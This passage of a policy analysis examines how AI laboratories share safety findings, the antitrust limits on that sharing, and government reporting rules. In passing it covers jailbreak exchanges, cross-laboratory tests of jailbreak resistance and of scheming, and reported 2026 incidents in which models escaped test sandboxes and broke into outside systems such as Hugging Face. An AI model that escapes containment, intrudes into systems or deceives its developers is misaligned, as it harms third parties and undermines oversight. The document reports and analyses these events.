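Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each side benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. This version is closer to AI development, where laboratories that are behind still train and release models.

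In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, in three versions with different maximum risks. Their choices depended mainly on the state of the race, and much less on the size of the risk or their own attitude to risk. Players who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, which supports the idea that laggards cut corners. But the three versions didn't vary what players knew about each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have been more careful if they hadn't known who was ahead.

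Nobody can measure m for AI, but many people now believe that a small lead could soon be worth a lot. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the alarm in November 2026 after a report suggested that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's own AI development. OpenAI published similar but less alarming evidence about itself. Some people feared that as early as the following summer, AI could train a more powerful successor without human help. If they were right, the first laboratory with such an AI could pull away from the others. Under Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, it would then be better to keep quiet about who is ahead.

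Yet politicians need this information too. Hashim and colleagues also report that Lori Trahan, a member of the US Congress, had added catastrophic risk from self-improving AI to her proposed AI law. Laboratories can't easily give legislators this information in public while hiding it from each other.

### Safety fixes, positions and methods

In the racing model, the effect of sharing depends on what a laboratory shares. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to get the same safety for half the loss of speed. If every team has it, the score becomes c − s/2. The race then works exactly as if µ had doubled, because each team's capability counts for twice as much relative to the speed it loses to precautions. At maximum enmity, going from µ = 1 to µ = 2 cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 33% if teams know only their own capabilities, and from 67% to 42% if they know everyone's. A laboratory that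 wants to avoid a disaster therefore has good reason to give the technique away, even to a competitor it dislikes.

Bostrom also favours sharing safety techniques, provided it doesn't reveal too much else. He suggested that outsiders may be especially useful for safety work, since developers get more feedback about their AI's power than about its safety, and can more easily fool themselves about the latter.

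His proviso matters because some safety techniques also make models more useful. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow human wishes. People rate a model's answers, and the model learns to produce better-rated ones. The technique also helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races between states, adds that competitors may respond to safer technology by taking greater risks with it, which can cancel out the benefit.

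Disclosing a laboratory's position in the race has mixed effects, for the reasons given in the racing models. Bostrom adds that openness about capabilities helps societies prepare and makes it easier for a government to take over a leading project, a takeover that could be good or bad depending on the government. Sometimes a laboratory also can't give a safety warning without revealing its position. If it tells rivals that its newest model can design a dangerous virus, they learn both that they should test for this danger and that a competitor has a model capable of it.

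Sharing a method for building stronger models usually makes a race closer. Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. A leader may then be unable to pause. He imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is working. A leader with a year's advantage could wait for it, but one with a two-month advantage would fall four months behind if it did. The same problem arises with precautions that make an AI slower or less capable, since a leader with a small advantage could lose it by taking them.

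The risk also depends on who gives the method to whom. In the example of A and B, with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3 and full knowledge of each other, the chance of disaster was 80%. If A gives B a method worth 0.2, the teams are level and the chance rises to 100%. If B gives A the same method, A's lead doubles to 0.4 and the chance falls to 60%. OpenAI's Charter clause would have sent help in the safer direction, from a laboratory that was behind to one that was ahead, and also removed a competitor. The risk depends heavily on the number of competitors. At µ = 2 and maximum enmity, five teams who know each other's capabilities have a 67% chance of disaster, compared with 42% for two.

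A leader may still have reason to help a rival if it gets something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the leader shares other discoveries if the side that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear power. Both sides have to prefer the deal to racing, and the paper finds that when the prize for winning is large, this is possible only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. For AI, a leader might offer medical discoveries or cheap use of its models, which would help the other side without teaching it to build a competing system.

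The objection to sharing methods has less force when the final stage of a race is far off because, as Bostrom pointed out, anything a laboratory publishes that early will probably have spread anyway by the time it matters. This was a reasonable defence of open publication in 2017, but it is much weaker for a training method found in late 2026 if the people who expect AI to start improving itself within a year are even roughly right.

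### What laboratories exchange

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement mostly covers safety knowledge. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes it as open only to member companies and aimed at serious risks such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Before the agreement, the Forum had helped alert researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several "jailbreaks", ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

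In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for handling questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum said its procedures protected trade secrets and complied with antitrust law, and it planned to try sharing with frontier AI companies outside its membership.

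These exchanges fit the first reason for telling rivals well, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. It is harder to judge how much they have achieved, because the Forum gave examples but no count of warnings sent or flaws repaired. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment in an online discussion, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The comment still describes private channels as promising, since a company's lawyers and press officers may let researchers show rivals work that they would never approve for publication.

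The Forum's more obvious limit is its membership. It had six members, all American companies, when its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), testified to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. Z.ai was not a member, although its open-weight models are within months of the best closed models in their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in one respect in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards to keep those safeguards from interfering with the tests. The companies published their results together on 27 August.

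OpenAI compared Anthropic's models with its own in four areas.

| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Obeying the developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | Best of all the models when the two conflicted, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Not making up facts | Declined to answer up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini declined less but made up more |
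| Not scheming against the people in charge | Sonnet 4 was among the best, with o3; Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering |

Anthropic found o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), their help included detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic considered none of the models it tested severely misaligned.

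The comparisons are rough, as OpenAI acknowledged. For the first test in the table, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had found while looking for ways to fool OpenAI's own models. Claude may have had other weaknesses that nobody was looking for, so its high score is partly a result of the method. A second laboratory is useful because it can look for weaknesses that the first did not. OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests because they covered situations its own did not, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing by its users.

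It is less clear whether the exercise led to any fixes. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, and pointed to improvements in GPT-5. But OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, before either company published its results, and did not say which improvements, if any, came from Anthropic's tests.

The exercise revealed little about who was ahead, because anyone could already use these models. The companies also remained protective of their products. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier the same month, after OpenAI programmers allegedly broke its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. The two companies could work together on safety while fighting over methods, roughly the division Bostrom recommends.

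By September 2026 the cooperation included a third laboratory. Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. The three were also planning a standards body based on a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the planned body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves.

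FINRA's examiners can inspect a broker's books without showing them to its competitors. An AI body with similar powers could check a laboratory's precautions without telling rivals how far ahead the laboratory was. But FINRA answers to a government regulator, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies hoped to launch their body by early 2027 without government oversight. Without that oversight, a laboratory that disliked the examiners' findings might be free to leave.

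## Commercial secrecy and antitrust law

A laboratory may believe that everyone would be safer if laboratories shared their findings and still keep its own secret, because sharing would put it at a disadvantage and much of the benefit would go to a competitor. Laboratories could address this by agreeing to share with each other, but antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to.

### Why each laboratory waits for the other

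Suppose laboratories A and B have each found a way to block a different attack on AI models. Each would gain $30 million from receiving the other's method and lose $10 million from sharing its own, because customers would lose a reason to prefer its product. The table shows A's gain first, then B's.

| | B shares | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | $20m, $20m | −$10m, $30m |
| **A keeps quiet** | $30m, −$10m | $0, $0 |

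Whatever B does, A is $10 million better off not sharing, and B is in the same position. So neither shares, and each ends up $20 million worse off than if both had shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The dilemma disappears if a rival's accident would hurt the sharing laboratory badly enough. If A expects an attack on B's model to cost A $15 million, perhaps through new rules for the whole industry, A gains $5 million by sharing even if B gives nothing back. Flaws in widely used encryption are an example, because the laboratories depend on it too.

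Suppose giving away a better training method costs a laboratory $50 million and receiving one is worth $30 million. If two laboratories share their methods with each other, each loses $20 million. They have no reason to make the exchange, even though their customers might gain a lot from cheaper models.

Repeated dealing can make sharing worthwhile in the first case. Suppose A and B expect to keep making discoveries, and each will stop sharing for good if the other withholds one. Let δ be the chance, after each exchange, that there will be another. In millions of dollars, sharing every time is worth 20 + 20δ + 20δ² + …, or 20/(1 − δ), while withholding earns 30 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing pays if δ is at least one third.

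That condition is easy to meet, but it assumes that B notices when A holds something back. B usually can't tell whether A is hiding a method or has none. If B catches A only one time in ten, δ has to be at least five sixths. It has to be just as high if B always notices but giving away this particular finding would cost A $100 million. Repeated dealing therefore works best for small, routine findings and worst for a major breakthrough near the end of a race, when a laboratory may not expect to need its rivals again.

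A neutral intermediary can stop either laboratory from receiving a method without sharing one. Laboratories A and B each deposit a method with the intermediary, which releases both or neither, so each laboratory chooses between $20 million and nothing. But the intermediary must know enough to reject a worthless deposit, and it can't ask for a finding it doesn't know exists.

A legal duty to share can make a laboratory disclose its breakthroughs even to a rival that gives nothing back. If the fine for secrecy is $50 million and regulators have a 30% chance of discovering it, secrecy costs the laboratory $15 million on average and saves it only $10 million.

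### What a laboratory has to lose

The cost of sharing can be far higher than $10 million. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling people that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. If investors valued a laboratory at $1 trillion and a secret training method accounted for 2% of that, giving the method away before the sale could cost its owners $20 billion. A share offering can also force some disclosure, because US law makes a company liable for leaving important facts out of its prospectus. But the duty covers facts that are important to investors, which may not include a danger that falls mostly on other people.

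US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A laboratory that explains a method to a rival without a confidentiality agreement may lose that protection. Even with an agreement, the rival's engineers will know that the approach works, which may save them months of failed experiments. The rival may also not want to hear about the method, because if it was already developing the same one, the conversation would expose it to an accusation of theft.

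Scientists also care about being first. After Anthropic published first on VP and VNP, OpenAI took care to date its own proof to 6 November. If it had shown Anthropic a draft that day, it might have struggled to prove later who had thought of what. This obstacle is easier to remove than the others, because an outside body can record when each laboratory deposited its result.

Sharing access to a model is risky because a rival can train its own model on the outputs, a practice called distillation. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of tasks and answers, for less than $500, and used them to train a small model called Alpaca to follow instructions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A rival that ran thorough safety tests on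 an unreleased model would also collect many useful answers. The owner could forbid the rival to train on them, but would have trouble detecting a breach.

Fear of copying can also lead laboratories to withhold evidence about safety. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Outsiders want to read that reasoning to check whether a model is planning something harmful.

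American laboratories have a common interest in stopping distillation. In April 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum. Antitrust law may still limit such cooperation. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue that a proposed bill would help keep the law from deterring legitimate joint work on AI security. Telling a rival how to recognise a fraudulent account would probably be lawful, but if several laboratories agreed to refuse the same customer, a court might treat the agreement as a boycott.

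### What competitors may tell each other

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement does competition more harm than good. Exchanging information usually falls under the rule of reason, although it can be evidence of a secret agreement on prices.

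| What rival laboratories exchange or agree | How a US court would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| Planned prices and discounts | Highly suspect, because each can match the other instead of undercutting it |
| How much computing each will offer customers | Highly suspect, because a shortage raises prices |
| Launch dates of new models | Suspect, because a laboratory has less reason to hurry if it knows its rival won't launch until June |
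| A software flaw, a jailbreak or a way to block one | Usually lawful |
| Results of safety tests | Usually lawful if they reveal no commercial plans |
| An agreement to delay a model or withhold a finding | Unclear |

In 2014 the two US antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told companies that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Such information is usually technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. But a careless warning can include commercial details as well. A laboratory can warn rivals that its next model can write dangerous malware without adding that the model is due in March at half the price, which competitors could use to decide when to launch and what to charge.

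Agreements to delay are harder to defend under antitrust law because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to discuss fees with a client before the client chose an engineer. It argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defence because the rule of reason does not allow the argument that competition itself is harmful. Laboratories that agree to slow down because racing makes AI unsafe would be making much the same argument.

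Laboratories could try to distinguish their case by arguing that a common safety standard might improve competition, since buyers who can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one can't reward the safer company. Courts have long allowed competitors to set product standards together. But under a standard, each company can launch as soon as it meets the test, whereas an agreed delay holds back even a company that is ready.

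Two cases against carmakers show how technical cooperation can delay improvements. In 1969 the Department of Justice accused the big American manufacturers of conspiring for years to hold back equipment that reduced smog. They had agreed to share their patents on it without charge, so no company could gain by inventing a better device that it would have to give to its rivals. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

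An agreement among laboratories not to publish a flaw until engineers have repaired it is easier to defend than an agreement not to release any stronger model for six months. The laboratories can keep selling their products while the flaw is repaired, and the agreement ends with the repair. The six-month agreement restricts what customers can buy.

The antitrust risk from the reported pauses in cryptography research may depend on why each company stopped. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each stopped because the NSA asked them to, they made no agreement with one another. If each stopped on condition that the others did, the NSA's approval might not protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' informal approval gave oil companies no immunity for an agreement that raised prices.

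### The waiver request and the lawsuit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for laboratories to slow down. He wrote that progress would still seem fast, but work on preventing harm would have time to keep up. He wanted the US government to mediate talks between laboratories, or at least to allow them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

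Altman then wrote that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements, but that it did not need an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) dates this reply to two days after Amodei's essay. The two men may have had different activities in mind. Exchanging test results probably needs no exemption, but agreeing on how fast to improve models might well need one.

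On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make them in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers across the country and are asking for a court order to stop the alleged agreement. They are also seeking three times their losses, the usual award in a successful private antitrust case.

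The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It also cites a statement, signed in July by senior staff at several laboratories, that mentioned "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone and called on the government to support a global effort. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers object to the companies restraining themselves together, but not to one company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation.

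The subscribers still have to show an agreement. Four executives can each say that AI should slow down without promising one another anything, and none of the quoted statements sets a speed or a date. Companies may also lobby the government together without breaking antitrust law. Conditional promises are riskier. Lawfare discusses an earlier Anthropic essay in which the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A rival that accepted such an offer would come much closer to making an agreement.

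Whatever its merits, the lawsuit may discourage companies from seeking legal advice in public. The subscribers treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. A cautious lawyer might now advise a laboratory against both requesting a waiver and coordinating.

Lawfare argues that the mere possibility of antitrust enforcement can stop risk-averse companies from cooperating. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that this harm is hard to see because the projects never happen. Its example is the 2025 exchange of safety tests between OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only public models. Antitrust worries may have contributed to that limit, but concern about distillation and the wish to hide unreleased products would explain it equally well. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust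 Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that laboratories already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

### Exemption, guidance or advance review

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which antitrust experts answered whether rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI abilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One preferred direct regulation of AI. Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, and noted that agencies can change guidance more easily. At least one would accept an exemption. The Chamber didn't publish a count, and it asked about slowing down, which is much harder to defend than sharing a warning.

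| Remedy | Does it stop private lawsuits? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption by statute | Yes, for conduct it covers | Hard to correct if Congress draws it badly |
| Agency guidance | No, though a judge may find it persuasive | The agencies can withdraw it |
| Advance review of a plan | No | Covers only the plan described, and can take months |

The second column shows a serious problem with the experts' preferred remedies. Subscribers filed the September lawsuit, and neither agency can prevent such suits. One expert suggested that the Supreme Court's decision in *Professional Engineers* may prevent courts from weighing safety against harm to competition. If so, agency guidance can't fix the problem, because the agencies can't overrule the Court.

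Lawfare suggests basing an antitrust exemption on the existing protection for companies that share cybersecurity information. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies can exchange details of threats and defences for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law. The protection doesn't extend to fixing prices, dividing up markets or exchanging plans for future competition. It would probably cover information about a flaw in encryption, but it would not cover information about a model's ability to design a biological virus.

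Congress wrote the 2015 law to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 1 October 2025. Congress revived it that November, but only until 30 January 2026, and then extended it to 30 September 2026. A laboratory relying on it after that date would need to confirm that Congress has renewed it again, and such short renewals make the law a poor basis for an arrangement meant to last for years.

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill on how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier that year, before negotiations.

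In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. According to the American Action Forum, they opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026 and told companies to consult the statutes and past cases in the meantime. They were still working on the guidance in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked experts what the guidance should cover. CEI, a free-market think tank, has asked the agencies to address AI safety and security specifically.

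A company can get a more precise answer by describing its plan in advance to the Department of Justice, which replies in a "business review letter" stating whether it currently intends to object. In 2014 the department told CyberPoint, a company planning a service for sharing information about cyberattacks, that it would not challenge the service. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Replies often take months, but in March 2020 the agencies promised to answer within seven days about projects to fight the pandemic.

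A laboratory that finds a dangerous flaw can't wait months for a letter from an antitrust agency. It would do better to ask the agency in advance to review a standing procedure that it could use as soon as it finds a flaw. The procedure would cover who contacts whom, what they may discuss and which commercial details they must leave out.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers partial protection from private lawsuits. Companies that notify the antitrust agencies of a joint research project can generally limit damages to actual losses. If subscribers proved losses of $100 million, the companies would owe $100 million instead of $300 million, plus legal costs. This protection suits joint research on safety tests much better than an agreement to slow down development.

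### Protection for the largest companies

Critics suspect that the laboratories want protection from competition more than safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to limit development together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called their campaign "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption the companies sought as broad, although Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

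The critics may have a point even if everyone involved is sincere. Four laboratories might each spend $40 billion a year on improving their models, largely to avoid losing customers to one another. If all four cut that spending by a quarter, they would save $40 billion a year between them and none would fall behind. Subscribers would pay the same price for models that improved more slowly. Karpf grants that Amodei's worries may be genuine, but notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race, so a general slowdown would help preserve its lead.

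Companies tend to share too few safety methods because sharing costs the giver money, but they may slow down together even when safety doesn't require it, because slowing down can save them money. An antitrust exemption that covered both might therefore produce a lot of slowing and not much sharing.

Safety standards can also keep out competitors. In the early 1980s, a US association that writes fire safety rules was considering whether to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Companies that sold the existing steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic ones at its annual meeting. They won by 394 votes to 390. They argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, which was a real safety question, but they had packed the meeting to protect their sales. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused them immunity from antitrust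 law.

A club of large laboratories could do something similar by writing tests that only a company with thousands of staff can afford, or by warning its members of a flaw months before smaller developers hear of it. ProMarket raises a related objection, that a private security alliance of AI companies that shares sensitive information without government oversight could itself break the Sherman Act. Members could partly answer this by sending safety warnings to every developer that needs them, including non-members, but they would find it harder to justify keeping a useful defence to themselves.

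If a delay is necessary, a government can require it by law, and a company that obeys isn't making a deal with its rivals. President Trump rejected calls for regulation in September. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation, which would leave the decision to Congress.

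## What laboratories must already report to governments

As of early December 2026, no US federal law generally requires a laboratory to tell the government about a breakthrough. The binding rules written for AI laboratories come from California, New York and the European Union. They require a report when a model has done serious harm, or when a company releases a model or trains one above a certain size. A laboratory that discovers something dangerous can usually keep it secret if the discovery has hurt nobody and the company isn't about to release anything.

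### The federal order of 2023

The federal government briefly required reports from AI companies. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect them regularly from companies training very large models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to describe the training, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and how the model performed in safety tests, including tests of its ability to find software flaws.

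The order covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days to do that many. For models that learned mainly from genetic and similar biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

The government might have learned from these reports that a model was good at finding flaws, but no company had to disclose the flaws themselves. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly. It never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

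### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and defines anyone who trains a model above it as a frontier developer. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue are large frontier developers and have extra duties.

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

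- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

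A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

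Deception is the only reporting trigger that can apply before anyone is harmed. The California Legislature wrote that reporting would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" in frontier models, but its list of incidents does not include the emergence of a dangerous ability.

Events in 2026 showed how much the list leaves out. Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models reaching the internet from test environments and entering other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In August OpenAI disclosed that a model had got past a barrier meant to keep it off the web and then broken into the AI company Hugging Face (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). If nobody was hurt and the damage was modest, California required a report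 only where the models had deceived their developers, and getting past a barrier isn't necessarily deception. The companies made these incidents public, but another company might have read the law narrowly and kept quiet.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, even if no harm has occurred. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, but they may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or national security.

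New York's RAISE Act will impose very similar duties from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein. The main difference is the deadline, which the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets at 72 hours after a developer decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that it has. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can add its own reporting requirements, so New York could widen the duty somewhat without passing another law.

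The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, went further by covering incidents that merely gave evidence of an increased risk of serious harm, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting in ways no user had requested. The break-ins of 2026 would have been much more likely to qualify. The maximum fines were also ten times as high as in the final law.

### The European Union

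The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The Commission learns from it that a large model exists or is coming, but little about what the model can do.

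Companies must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The damage doesn't have to reach $1 billion, but some damage must have occurred.

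A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how companies can meet the Act's requirements. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The code counts cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights as breaches, so for models on the European market it probably covers some break-ins that California's list leaves out. Before selling a model in Europe, signatories also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation of people. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way.

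The EU AI Act's duties for companies that make general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine those companies a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, mainly those covering high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment software.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
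| Who reports | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Providers of models above 10^25 operations |
| Main triggers | Critical safety incident; risk assessment of internal use | The same | Serious incident; crossing the size threshold; release |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office of the European Commission |
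| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

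The fines differ far more than the deadlines. For a laboratory with yearly sales of $50 billion, the European Union's maximum of 3% of turnover is $1.5 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million. California and New York require smaller developers to report incidents too, but their fines for failing to report apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

California may pass confidential incident reports to the federal government, the governor or the legislature, after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets and national security. New York may also share the reports it receives with other government bodies. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a laboratory and a federal agency, so a laboratory that had promised the agency secrecy might not have to tell the state.

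### Voluntary testing and the White House Accord

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The UK's AISI has similar voluntary arrangements, and in late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested new models from both companies before release.

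Laboratories face no fine for breaking these agreements, but the testing has found problems. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. A skilled attacker could have combined them to impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Giving governments access to a model is a poor substitute for telling them what the laboratory has already found with it. Government testers with a few weeks and many other dangers to check would be unlikely to find an attack like the one on HAWK.

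The most prominent voluntary commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company, and OpenAI's president. "Super intelligence" here just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out. The text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

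- monitoring of its models during training and use, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

All the reports go to the company's own board. The Accord doesn't commit companies to telling the government, a rival or the public what they have found. The nearest commitment is to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, and the companies might exchange findings at those meetings.

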